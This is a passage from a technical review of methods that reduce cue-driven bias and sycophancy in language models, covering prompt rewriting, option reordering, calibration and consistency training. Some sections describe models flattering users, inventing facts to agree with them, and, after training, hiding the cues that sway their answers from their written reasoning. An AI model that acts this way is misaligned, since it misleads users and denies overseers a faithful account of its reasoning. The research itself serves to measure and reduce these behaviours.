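The method also helped less on hard dilemmas. In the most complex quarter, the rate fell from 17.0 to 12.2 percent, which was not statistically significant. When two of the models could answer freely, the method lowered the rate from 40 percent to 27.5 percent for GPT-4o Mini and 30 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because they come from 40 dilemmas on which the method had already worked with fixed options, and the intervals for the reductions still include zero. A lower rate doesn't guarantee better decisions, because a strong preference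 for one option would lower it too.

Instructions can reduce sycophancy in recent models, but they can also make models withhold appropriate validation from users. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told them to prioritize accuracy. Both effects appeared in all eight models. A prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still made models withhold appropriate validation more often in two of the four models tested with it.

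An instruction may also help a model resist open pressure but not an assumption built into the question. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, two prompts against sycophancy reduced how often Llama 3.1 8B reversed a moral judgment under pressure, from 33 percent to 18 and 14 percent. Its agreement with the user's framing of open-ended questions fell only from 97 percent to 95 and 93 percent. The prompts were less reliable on a second model, where one lowered reversals from 54 to 48 percent and the other raised them to 61 percent.

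Label preferences are even harder to reduce by prompting. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, told GPT-3.5 that the options were in random order and that it should consider them fairly. They then measured how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. The standard deviation was 5.5 points without the instruction, 6.1 with it, and 4.5 with a chain of thought. Kraishan's instruction to restate every number removed only about a tenth of the effect of numerical anchors.

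### Rewriting the prompt

Deleting a cue is more reliable than asking the model to ignore it. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) had Llama 2 70B extract the question and the unbiased part of the user's text, leaving out opinions. The model then answered from the extracted text alone.

In one example, a user asked which American actor also performs with the band Dogstar and suggested Johnny Depp. With the original prompt, the model congratulated the user for being right and made up a history of Depp in the band, but with the rewritten prompt it correctly answered Keanu Reeves. The table shows accuracy on 200 such prompts, in which the user suggested the right answer, suggested a wrong one, or doubted the right one.

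| What the model read before answering | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 62.8% |
| Original prompt with an instruction to answer without bias | 71.7% |
| Original and rewritten prompts together | 74.5% |
| Rewritten prompt only | 80.3% |
| Clean prompt | 82.0% |

Rewriting recovered about nine-tenths of the accuracy lost to the opinions. A third of that gain disappeared when the model could still see the original, so deleting the original matters, not just the extra processing. Rewriting also helped with irrelevant facts, raising accuracy from 51.7 to 61.3 percent on mathematics problems to which Weston and Sukhbaatar had added a distracting sentence on the same topic.

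But rewriting removes correct suggestions along with wrong ones. Correct suggestions had raised accuracy above that of the clean prompt, and the rewritten prompts lost this benefit. If the user is a doctor describing a diagnosis, the deleted opinion may be the best evidence in the prompt. The model doing the rewriting also reads the cue and can be wrong about what is relevant. Weston and Sukhbaatar noticed that weaker models sometimes cut off long passages when copying them.

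A milder rewrite keeps the user's idea but turns the statement into a question. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested how the form of a user's input affects sycophancy. According to Science in Parliament's *Why Asking Better Questions Can Improve AI Chatbot Answers*, the study covered 440 prompt variations on models including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and turning statements into questions reduced agreement bias by 24 percent. The rewrite removes the user's stated conviction but may still name an option, and in FramingQA naming a wrong option was enough to lower accuracy. An open question such as "What kind of legal problem is this?" is therefore safer than "Is this a consumer problem?"

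Rewriting the prompt can address any bias caused by text that can be deleted, such as opinions, weak arguments, stray numbers and planted answers. The order of the options and a model's preference for a particular answer letter remain after rewriting. Gain-loss wording is also difficult to remove, because the rewritten description still has to present the outcome in some way.

### Showing the model the opposite wording

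A model can instead consider both wordings of a question before it gives its final answer. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) does this for questions about social stereotypes, where "Who is more rational?" and "Who is more emotional?" can bring out different degrees of bias. The model first answers the original question, then rewrites the question in the opposite framing. It uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering fairly and consistently, and then revises its first answer. This takes four model calls per question.

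Lim and colleagues measure the difference between the framings as

framing disparity = bias under positive wording − bias under negative wording

For example, on questions about disability, Llama 3.1 8B had a bias score of 0.9 under positive wording and 13.1 under negative wording, for a disparity of −12.3. A score of zero means no lean towards or against the stereotype.

Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, DeFrame reduced the gap in bias between wordings by 92 percent and overall bias by 93 percent on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes. Other prompting methods also lowered average bias, but on two further benchmarks they often left the gap in place or widened it. This can happen because a method that lowers bias equally under both wordings does not narrow the gap.

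Testing the parts separately suggests that the opposite wording is not the main reason bias fell. On the disability questions, just asking Llama 3.1 8B to revise its answer lowered the bias score from 7.0 to 1.5 and the size of the disparity from 12.3 to 2.1. Adding the guideline and the opposite wording lowered both to 0.2. On gender questions, revision alone increased the disparity from 3.9 to 5.1, while the full method lowered it to 2.5.

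The BBQ questions in this test also lack the information needed to choose between two groups, so "Unknown" is always correct. A model that always answered "Unknown" out of caution would show no bias and no disparity, even if it never compared the wordings. Testing DeFrame on questions that contain enough information would show whether it makes models consistent without making them evasive.

For decisions that involve probabilities, stating the chances of both success and failure may have much of the same effect, as it did in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Neither approach reduces a label preference, which stays the same under both wordings.

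### Reordering the options

Reordering leaves the bias in each run but makes it favor different options. Zheng and colleagues write the combined probability of an option as

P(option) = average over orders of P(the letter attached to that option in that order)

Suppose a model compares reports X and Y and leans towards whichever comes first. It gives X a probability of 80 percent when X is first, but only 40 percent when Y is first. Its choice depends on the order, but averaging the two runs gives X 60 percent and Y 40 percent, so the combined answer is X. If the model had given the first report 80 percent both times, the result would be a tie, as with the position lock described earlier.

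When a model provides only written answers, researchers can instead ask the same question with the options in different orders and take the most common answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, with Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth as options, in four orders that each start with a different city. If it answers Canberra when Canberra comes first and Sydney in the other three orders, the vote is three to one for Sydney, which is wrong. Reordering corrects for the model's bias toward the first option, but not for its mistaken belief about Sydney, which stays the same wherever Sydney appears in the list.

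For the same reason, the vote would not remove the effect of a user's remark that the answer is Sydney. The effect of a hint that names a letter, such as "I think it's B", would largely cancel out because B is a different city in each order. However, three of the four prompts would then misreport what the user believes.

Four options can be ordered in 24 ways. Zheng and colleagues use only four of these orders, rotating the list (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) so that every option appears under every letter once. If each answer takes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, rotation uses 8,000 tokens per question, while all 24 orders would use 48,000. Rotation mostly keeps the same options next to each other, so it may not cancel any effect of reading one option right after another. However, other sets of four balanced orders produced similar results.

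Reordering addresses both position and letter preferences, and it works on any model that answers prompts. It is less suitable when the order carries meaning, as with "none of the above", which refers to the options before it (He, Zheng and Han, 2026, *A Survey on Selection Bias in Large Language Models*). It also takes many runs for long lists, since even rotating 20 documents takes 20 runs.

### Dividing out a label preference

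Calibration, in this context, means estimating how much a model favors each label regardless of the question and correcting its probabilities accordingly. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, estimated the preference by replacing the question with text that has no content, such as "N/A". The corrected probability is

corrected P(label) = [P(label | question) / P(label | "N/A")] / total

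where the total is the sum of the bracketed ratios over all labels. In their example, GPT-3 classifies film reviews as positive or negative after two worked examples, one of each. Given "N/A" as the review, it assigned 61.8 percent to "Positive". Suppose it assigns 58 percent to "Positive" for a real review. The ratios are 58/61.8 = 0.94 for "Positive" and 42/38.2 = 1.10 for "Negative", so the corrected probability of "Positive" is 46 percent and the classification changes.

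Zheng and colleagues estimate the preference from real questions, which avoids relying on an artificial input. They assume that

P(letter | question, order) ∝ preference for the letter × belief in the option under it

and run a small sample of questions in all four rotated orders. Each option appears under each letter once, so when they average the logarithms of the probabilities over the four orders, the beliefs contribute equally to every letter. Any remaining difference between letters is the preference. For all other questions, one run is enough:

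belief in the option ∝ P(letter | question) / preference for the letter

Running 5 percent of the questions in four orders and the rest in one takes an average of 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15 runs per question, compared with 4 for rotating every question. The correction mainly changed low-confidence answers.

Newer tests show the estimate can be badly wrong. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, applied the "N/A" method to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. It raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points on questions with two or three possible answers but lowered it by 9.5 to 14 points on four-option MMLU questions, where it made the model's choice of letters less even. Their own method subtracts each label's average log-probability on 100 questions whose correct answers are evenly distributed. It raised accuracy on one set of yes/no reading questions from 59 to 88 percent and changed accuracy on the MMLU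 questions by less than one point.

These corrections rarely carry over to new conditions. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80 percent of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. By this standard, 22 percent of transfers to another dataset succeeded, and only 10 percent of those to another model or prompt format. Zheng and colleagues had found that their estimates carried over reasonably well between subject areas, but they did not require transfers to keep a fixed share of the benefit. It is safest to estimate the preference again whenever the model, the prompt or the type of question changes.

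Estimating a model's preference from its ordinary outputs risks treating a real imbalance in the correct answers as bias. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that averages the model's probabilities over past inputs, raises the average to the power of 0.75 and divides new probabilities by the result. Because the power is below 1, this removes only part of the apparent preference. If 90 percent of the correct answers are "no", the average reflects this as well as any bias, and dividing by it lowers accuracy.

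In their survey, He and colleagues conclude that calibration works well on label preferences but often fails to remove position bias. One likely reason is that a position effect can depend on the options, as it did when Qwen3 8B compared investment portfolios, so a single correction can't fit every case. Calibration also doesn't remove the effect of a user's hint, because the hint changes the model's belief in an option and not just its preference for a letter.

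### Calibration after a long chain of thought

All these corrections apply to a label's probability when the model answers. Once the model has reasoned to an answer, that probability is a poor measure of the model's preference among labels. Suppose the reasoning ends by choosing hydrogen, listed as option A, and the model then gives A odds of 99 to 1 over C. If its preference for label A over label C is 55 to 15, dividing it out leaves odds of 27 to 1, so the answer is still A.

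If the preference influenced which option the model argued for, it had its effect hundreds of words earlier. The overall probability of an answer is

P(answer) = sum over possible chains of P(chain) × P(answer | chain)

Calibrating the final letter changes only the letter's probability given the chain of thought, but the bias may be in the probability of the chain itself. Nobody can list all the chains a model might write, and a placeholder question such as "N/A" gives the model nothing comparable to reason about. Researchers would have to sample many complete chains to estimate the preference, which would remove most of calibration's compute savings over reordering the options.

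Recent work still mostly avoids this problem. Bhatt and Ivanova limited their models to one-token answers. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) corrects diffusion models during generation, as they fill in text over several rounds, but it corrects ordinary left-to-right models only when scoring labels. APriCoT balances the reasoning itself by giving each option its own chains of thought. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) adopts this method for multiple-choice questions with long written answers.

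### Sampling more chains from the same prompt

A common way to improve a reasoning model's accuracy is to sample several chains of thought and take the most frequent answer. This reduces random variation because unusual mistakes in individual chains get outvoted. But a cue, an unfavorable order or a label preference affects all the chains in the same direction. For an estimate averaged over n independent chains,

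expected squared error = bias² + variance / n

More chains shrink the second term and leave the first unchanged.

Majority voting can even increase the bias. Suppose a model chooses between two options and is right in 60 percent of chains on the clean prompt, but only 40 percent when a cue favors the wrong option. The biased reasoning rate for single chains is 60 − 40 = 20 points. With a majority vote over 25 independent chains, the model is right about 85 percent of the time on the clean prompt and 15 percent with the cue, so the biased reasoning rate rises to about 69 points.

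Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers per prompt from GPT-3.5 because its probabilities were not available. The samples only approximated the model's biased preferences, and the researchers still had to vary the order of the options to correct those biases. Someone who can run four chains per question should therefore draw one from each of four rotated orders, which takes about as much compute as drawing four from a single order and also balances position and letter preferences. They would still have to remove any hint from the prompt before sampling.

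## Training a model to answer the same with and without the cue

Removing a cue from a prompt helps only with that prompt. Consistency training changes the model so that it responds to a prompt with a cue as it would to the same prompt without it. Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the version that most later work builds on. BCT is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on examples that the model writes itself.

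### From a clean answer to a training example

BCT has three steps:

1. Have the model answer the clean prompt step by step, and save its reasoning and answer.
2. Add a cue to the prompt that points to a randomly chosen option.
3. Fine-tune the model on the cued prompt, with the saved reasoning as the response it should give.

In the earlier oil spill example, when the prompt had no cue, GPT-3.5 reasoned that spills reduce the nutrients available to plants and chose A. A training example would keep this response but add "I think the answer is B" to the question.

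If y₁, y₂, …, yₙ are the tokens of the saved response, training minimizes

loss = −[log P(y₁ | cued prompt) + log P(y₂ | cued prompt, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | cued prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the reasoning it wrote without the cue, even when the prompt contains the cue. The loss covers every token, so training affects each step of the reasoning as well as the final answer letter.

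BCT doesn't need correct answers, because it trains the model to repeat its answer to the clean prompt when the cue is added. If the model wrongly chose C on the clean prompt, it learns to choose C with the cue too. BCT therefore doesn't correct errors the model makes without the cue, but it works on questions that are too hard for people to grade.

The cue has to be right some of the time, or the model could learn a new bias, avoiding whatever option a user suggests. If the cue is picked at random from four options, it matches the saved answer in a quarter of the examples, however accurate the model is. The cue then gives no information about the saved answer, and the model can do no better than ignore it. If every cue instead named a wrong option, and the model were right on 80 percent of clean prompts with its errors spread evenly over the wrong options, the cue would match the saved answer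 in only about 7 percent of examples. The model could then lower its loss by avoiding the suggested option.

### Nine biases in GPT-3.5

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on only one kind of cue, the user's suggested answer, and held out eight other biases for testing. They used 10,000 prompt-response pairs, half with a chain of thought and half with immediate answers. GPT-4 wrote 64 paraphrases of the user's suggestion, and the researchers varied its place in the prompt. They also added 10,000 ordinary instructions with GPT-3.5's own responses to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions.

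Further training a model on its own outputs might change its behavior even without any cues, so the researchers also trained a control model on clean prompts paired with clean responses, using the same mixture and number of tokens. They repeated each kind of training eight times and averaged the results. For most biases, they tested the models on 600 questions from four datasets that they had not used in training.

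Two of the biases, hindsight and the distractor fact, are new here. In the hindsight test, the model judges whether a bet was worth taking. In the worked examples, good bets always win and bad ones always lose, but in the final question the result goes against the odds. The distractor fact is a remark, for example that option B begins with L, the twelfth letter of the alphabet. The table gives biased reasoning rates in percentage points, except for order and "Are you sure?", where it gives the percentage of changed answers.

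| Bias | Before training | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Planted answer | 33 | 32 | 25 |
| Example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Wrong argument | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Black squares | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Hindsight | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Distractor fact | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Order of two texts | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of the eight held-out biases | 43 | 38 | 27 |

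BCT nearly eliminated the effect of suggested answers and reduced the held-out biases by an average of 16 points, or 37 percent. The control lowered the held-out average by 5 points, so about 11 of BCT's 16 points came from training on cues. For the black squares, the control produced more than half of BCT's improvement.

The training carried over unevenly to other cues, and Chua and colleagues see no obvious pattern. The effect of asking "Are you sure?" fell by two-thirds, even though the question names no option. Planted answers name an option, as suggestions do, but their effect fell by only a quarter. So even if GPT-3.5 processes suggestions and planted answers through largely the same attention heads, as the small open models described earlier do, a remedy for one won't necessarily work on the other.

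The wrong argument still had the strongest influence. A model can learn to ignore "I think it's B" without learning to check an argument for B.

Variety in the training cues mattered more than the number of BCT examples. Bias in held-out tests fell by only 20 percent when training used a single wording of the user's remark, but by 34 percent when just 2,000 of the 100,000 training examples were BCT examples. Training almost entirely on immediate answers reduced bias in chain-of-thought answers by 30 percent, which suggests that cues affect both kinds of answer partly in the same way.

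### Changes in the reasoning and side effects

BCT also reduced coherent biased reasoning, the kind readers are least likely to notice. Chua and colleagues rated the coherence of responses to MMLU questions without knowing which model had written them. Coherent biased reasoning made up 27.2 percent of GPT-3.5's responses before training, 21.9 percent in the control and 15.1 percent after BCT. Incoherent biased reasoning fell less, from 24.1 to 20.8 percent.

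Accuracy on clean prompts fell slightly, from 62.9 percent before training to 61.5 percent after BCT. It fell about as much in the control, to 61.1 percent, so the loss probably came from the extra fine-tuning and not from the cues. The score on MT-Bench, a test of instruction-following, barely changed (8.35 before and 8.41 after), although it fell slightly when the researchers left out the ordinary instructions.

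BCT did more harm on a harder test, which requires a model to follow instructions that look like mistakes, such as copying a text exactly, including its small errors. Accuracy fell from 52.4 to 45.0 percent after BCT, compared with 49.5 percent in the control. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model, having learned to ignore misleading statements, also began to ignore instructions that only seemed misleading.

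### Order and paraphrases

BCT reduced order bias no more than the control did, probably because every prompt has some order, so none is free of the cue. Researchers could choose one order as the reference and train the model to give the same answer in the other. But if the model picks report X in the reference order only because X comes first, it would learn to pick X in both orders, which would make it consistent without improving its choice. Combining the model's answers from several orders would give a safer training target.

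BCT fails to remove a base-rate preference for a similar reason. If a model favors the letter A, that preference affects its answers to clean prompts, and BCT copies those answers into the training data.

Consistency across paraphrases did not improve either. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten versions of each of 600 questions, with changes such as slang, typos or irrelevant context, and checked that the correct answer stayed the same. They measured the spread of a model's ten answers by their entropy,

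H = −[P(A) log₂ P(A) + P(B) log₂ P(B) + …]

where each P is the share of versions that received that answer. Ten identical answers give 0, and seven A's, two B's and one C give 1.16 bits. GPT-3.5 averaged 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 after both BCT and the control training. GPT-4 averaged 0.76, so there was room for improvement.

Unlike with order, this kind of training is possible with paraphrases, because researchers could use the answer to a plain wording as the target for all the other wordings. The result still shows that a model trained to ignore users' suggestions has not learned to ignore irrelevant features in general.

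### Matching internal states

BCT compares what a model writes, but researchers can also compare what happens inside it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a general formula that covers both approaches:

loss = average of d(f(version 1 of the prompt), f(version 2 of the prompt))

Here f is the output or internal state that should stay the same, and d measures the difference. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which uses the model's activations as f. Activations are the lists of numbers that represent each token after each layer.

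The idea came from activation patching, described earlier for attention heads. The researchers ran Gemma 2 2B on cued prompts and replaced its activations with those from the clean prompts. When they did this at every layer and every position in the prompt, the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent without patching. Patching a single layer raised the figure to only 65 percent.

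The 86 percent is close to the highest rate expected. Gemma got 39 percent of the clean questions wrong, and if those errors were spread evenly over three wrong options, it would choose the suggested one 13 percent of the time. Restoring the clean activations therefore removed almost all of the suggestion's effect.

ACT trains the model to produce such activations by itself. Its loss is

loss = average over layers and shared positions of ‖h(cued prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

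where h is an activation in the model during training, h₀ is the matching activation in the original model, and ‖ ‖² adds up the squared differences between their numbers. The training uses no responses at all, so the model never sees an example of the answer it should give.

The loss covers only the ending that the two prompts share. For example, in the prompt "I like answer A, but what do you think? What is 2 + 2?", the shared ending is "What is 2 + 2?" because the clean prompt lacks the first sentence. Text before the cue needs no correction because causal masking keeps the cue from affecting it. Irpan and colleagues first tried training on all positions, but the model's behavior became unstable.

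This restriction weakens ACT when a cue comes late in the prompt, because few tokens follow it. Gupta and colleagues trained models with every cue before the question, then tested them with the cues moved. Among cues that had influenced the original Llama 3.1 8B about equally often, ACT removed 82 percent of the cue-following when the cue came before the answer options and 17 percent when it came after them. With the cue at the very end, ACT removed less than a tenth in both models they tested.

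### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues compared ACT and BCT with two other training methods. The first was supervised fine-tuning on responses that GPT-3.5 had written for the earlier study by Chua and colleagues. The second was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make one response more probable relative to another. They used the model's reply to the clean prompt as the preferred response and its reply to the cued prompt as the rejected one.

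In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage of MMLU questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and the second is its accuracy on clean MMLU questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with its thinking turned off, so its results do not show how the methods affect long reasoning.

| Model | Before training | Old responses | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.8 / 52.8 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
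| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 70.3 / 77.3 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 64.0 / 65.3 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 73.0 / 79.7 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 81.4 / 66.4 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

ACT and BCT improved resistance by 10 to 15 points in the Gemma models, with little change in accuracy. But ACT reached only 64 percent resistance on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 86 percent with patching. On Gemini, ACT's gain of 0.7 points was within the margin of error, and BCT gained 3.2 points. By the same estimate of chance errors, Gemini could have gained about 11 points.

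Training on the old responses hurt Gemini, the strongest model, the most, lowering its accuracy from 90.3 to 66.4 percent. Training on text from a much weaker model can make a strong model worse, so developers who use BCT should generate new responses for each model. DPO was the best method for the smallest model but made Gemini follow wrong suggestions more often than before.

All the training cues in this study named wrong options, so the models may have improved partly by learning to avoid whatever the user suggests. The tests would not detect this because their cues were wrong too. Irpan and colleagues judge BCT easier to use than ACT because it needs no access to activations. BCT also did better at teaching models to refuse disguised harmful requests.

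### Two methods, two kinds of change

ACT and BCT seem to change a model in different ways even when they produce similar scores. In Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations for clean and cued prompts further apart, while ACT barely lowered BCT's loss. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) also tested two methods that, like ACT, match internal states. One of them, attention consistency training, matches how much attention each head gives each token. ACT and these two methods shifted the model's activations in similar directions, but BCT shifted them in a different one.

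In that study, attention consistency training cut the rate of biased reasoning on a held-out test to 2 percent of its original level, averaged over five models, and clearly outperformed BCT. Gupta and colleagues got a different ranking when they trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same data with each method. On Gemma, BCT reduced how often the model followed suggested answers by at least three-quarters, while ACT and attention consistency training reduced it by about half. On Llama, BCT produced the smallest reduction.

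The position of the cue explains much of the internal methods' weakness. Every method removed at least 80 percent of the cue-following for suggested answers when the cue came first, as in training, but ACT and attention consistency training removed only 14 to 28 percent when it came after the options. A test that always puts the cue first therefore favors methods that match internal states.

Transfer was also weaker to other kinds of cue than to suggested answers, and BCT barely changed Llama's response to these other cues. The result for GPT-3.5 was more encouraging, but the two experiments differ in more than the model. Gupta and colleagues used 1,213 questions and immediate answers, and kept the cue in one place during training. They also found that correct cues lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

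Gautam and colleagues found that training Gemma 3 27B with BCT only on disguised harmful requests unexpectedly reduced its biased reasoning rate for suggested answers by 58 percent. However, none of the methods worked on a sycophancy benchmark from Anthropic, so success on multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer may not extend to other forms of agreement.

### Reasoning models

Long reasoning increases the compute BCT needs, since each example may contain thousands of tokens that the model has to learn to reproduce. ACT avoids this because its loss covers only tokens before the response. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) applied ACT to about six shared tokens just before the reasoning in five models. ACT held up better than BCT in most tests against attackers trained to defeat it. The tests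 used hostile prompts, not users' opinions on factual questions, so they show that ACT can work with long reasoning but not that it reduces sycophancy in that reasoning.

A different extension keeps the comparison of outputs but lets the model write new responses throughout training. In BCT, the model learns from text it wrote without a cue, so it gets no practice at recovering once its own reasoning has started to follow one. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, address this with two copies of the same model. The student reads the cued prompt and writes a response. The teacher, which does not change during training, reads the clean prompt and computes how probable it finds each token of the student's response. The difference for each token is

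δ = log P_student(token | cued prompt, response so far) − log P_teacher(token | clean prompt, response so far)

Training reduces this difference, averaged over the responses the student writes. In one example, the student reasoned that the user was confident in D and so probably wanted D. A teacher that has not seen the user's remark would give that sentence a low probability. In a hypothetical case where the student gave a token a probability of 50 percent and the teacher gave it 1 percent, δ would be ln 50, or about 3.9. It would be 0 if both gave the token the same probability.

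Han and colleagues trained three reasoning models on 14,222 pairs of prompts (somewhat fewer for the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-20b) and tested them on 6,000 others. The table gives the models' biased reasoning rates in percentage points.

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning as in BCT | On-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Nemotron-30B | 13.3 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
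| gpt-oss-20b | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

On-policy training removed 74 to 79 percent of the bias, compared with 36 to 50 percent for fine-tuning. Both methods trained only on cues that suggested wrong answers, which could have taught the models to avoid suggested options. A model that did this would choose those options less often with the cue than without it, making its bias rate negative. The rates stayed above zero, so on average the models did not overcorrect.

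One question asked which factor increases the risk of lung cancer. The correct answer was high-dose beta-carotene supplements, but the prompt attributed a wrong answer to "a leading expert". The fine-tuned Qwen model cited a clinical trial that supported the correct answer, but then gave the expert's answer instead. After on-policy training, the model cited the same trial and answered correctly.

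On-policy training also did less damage to other abilities. Fine-tuning lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on science, mathematics and instruction-following tests by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training kept them within about 7 points of the original. However, the comparison was unequal because the student generated four responses per prompt during on-policy training, whereas fine-tuning used one saved response per question. On-policy training took about 48 hours for the three models, and fine-tuning took about 2.5 hours, including data generation.

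The test cues were all user suggestions or similar appeals, so the results do not show whether on-policy training carries over better to planted answers or misleading examples. Like BCT, on-policy training also depends on good behavior without the cue, because the student learns only from what the teacher does with the clean prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Gupta and colleagues report that models that were already sycophantic became more so after consistency training, with a statistically significant increase for ACT.

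## Whether trained models ignore cues, judge them or hide them

A low biased reasoning rate after consistency training does not show whether the model has learned to ignore cues, to judge them by how trustworthy their source is, or to leave them out of its written reasoning while they still affect some of its answers. A model might also do more than one of these, for example by ignoring most cues and hiding the influence of the rest.

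### Evidence that would separate them

Researchers cannot tell whether a model ignores cues or judges them if they only test cues towards wrong options, because both kinds of model would resist a bad suggestion. They also need to test cues towards correct options, preferably from sources that differ in reliability.

To detect concealment, researchers have to look at the answers that a cue still changes and count how often the reasoning mentions the cue. If a model mentions users' opinions less often overall, it may have stopped using them, in which case there is nothing to disclose.

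| What the model learned | Wrong cue, poor source | Correct cue, good source | Reasoning when a cue changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| To disregard cues | Little effect | Little effect | Few such cases |
| To weigh cues | Little effect | Large effect | Gives the cue as a reason |
| To hide cues | Some effect | Some effect | Leaves the cue out |

### Concealment after BCT

BCT could plausibly teach models to hide cues. The saved response comes from a clean prompt, so it never mentions a cue. Training on it discourages a model from writing "The user prefers B, but the evidence points to A" as much as it discourages giving in to the user.

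*Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b. The researchers trained the models on prompts that contained an argument for a wrong option, then tested them on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The test prompts contained either the same kind of cue or one of five kinds not used in training: suggested answers, planted answers, distractor facts, wrongly labeled examples and black squares. Each model answered every question once with the cue and once without it. When the cue changed a model's answer to the cued option, the researchers checked whether the response contained anything that would make no sense without the cue.

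After BCT, both models mentioned the cue substantially less often in these cases. This was true for the trained cue and, on average, for the held-out cues. A control trained on clean prompts mentioned the cue about as often as the original model, so ordinary fine-tuning does not explain the drop.

Chance could explain part of the fall in the rate of mentions. The models got only 10 to 18 percent of the clean questions right, and a model that guesses will sometimes switch to the cued option by chance, with no influence to disclose. If training removes real cue effects, these accidental switches make up more of the remaining cases, and the rate falls even if the model mentions every cue that affects its answer. In an invented example, 20 of 30 switches come from the cue and the model mentions it in all 20, a rate of 67 percent. If training leaves 5 real switches and the same 10 accidental ones,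 and the model still mentions the cue in all 5, the rate drops to 33 percent.

But in gpt-oss-20b, BCT did not significantly reduce switching towards held-out cues, so the mix of real and accidental switches probably changed little. Mentions of the cues still fell, which makes concealment the better explanation, at least for this model.

### Matching how often the model follows a cue

Imran and colleagues propose rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), which compares only how often a model chooses the cued option. For each training question, the model writes 128 responses to the cued prompt and 128 to the clean prompt. Each response to the cued prompt then receives

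reward = −(p − p_ref) × (T − p)

where p is the share of cued-prompt responses that choose the cued option, p_ref is the same share for the clean prompt, and T is 1 if this particular response chose that option and 0 if it did not.

Suppose the model chooses the cued option in 40 percent of responses with the cue and 5 percent without it. The rewards are

- for a response that chose it: −(0.40 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.40) = −0.21
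- for any other response: −(0.40 − 0.05) × (0 − 0.40) = +0.14

Training on these rewards moves p from 40 percent towards the clean rate of 5 percent. The rewards shrink as the gap closes and reach zero when the rates match. If p dropped below the clean rate, to 2 percent, the sign would flip, and a response that chose the cued option would receive a reward of about +0.03. This discourages the model from learning to avoid whatever option a user suggests, which is a risk when every training cue is wrong.

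The formula doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a response that discusses the user's argument and rejects it gets the same reward as one that never mentions it.

RMCT used 64 training questions and BCT used 2,048, but RMCT's 64 questions required 16,384 responses. BCT reduced switching more than RMCT on the trained cue. On the held-out cues, the two methods worked equally well for Llama, but only RMCT produced a reliable average reduction for gpt-oss-20b. BCT did not, mainly because it made the model follow planted answers more often.

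RMCT did not significantly reduce mentions of any held-out cue in either model, and in gpt-oss-20b mentions rose on average. In Llama, both methods reduced switching by the same amount but only BCT reduced mentions, which is further evidence against the chance explanation.

However, gpt-oss-20b mentioned the trained cue less often after RMCT too. Rewarding only the answer can still affect the reasoning. If nearly every response that mentions a cue also follows it, a reward that discourages following the cue will also discourage mentioning it. Imran and colleagues suggest adding a separate reward for mentioning cues, but they did not test one. They also counted oblique references as mentions, which a reader who did not know about the cue might miss.

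RMCT can work without a clean prompt, because it can train a model to give an answer at the same rate across several versions of a prompt, using the average rate as the target. This makes it a candidate for reducing order bias, where BCT has no neutral version to learn from. If a model chose report X 80 percent of the time when it came first and 40 percent when it came second, the target for both orders would be 60 percent. Imran and colleagues excluded order bias from their tests, so it is unknown whether RMCT reduces it.

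### A penalty that reached the reasoning

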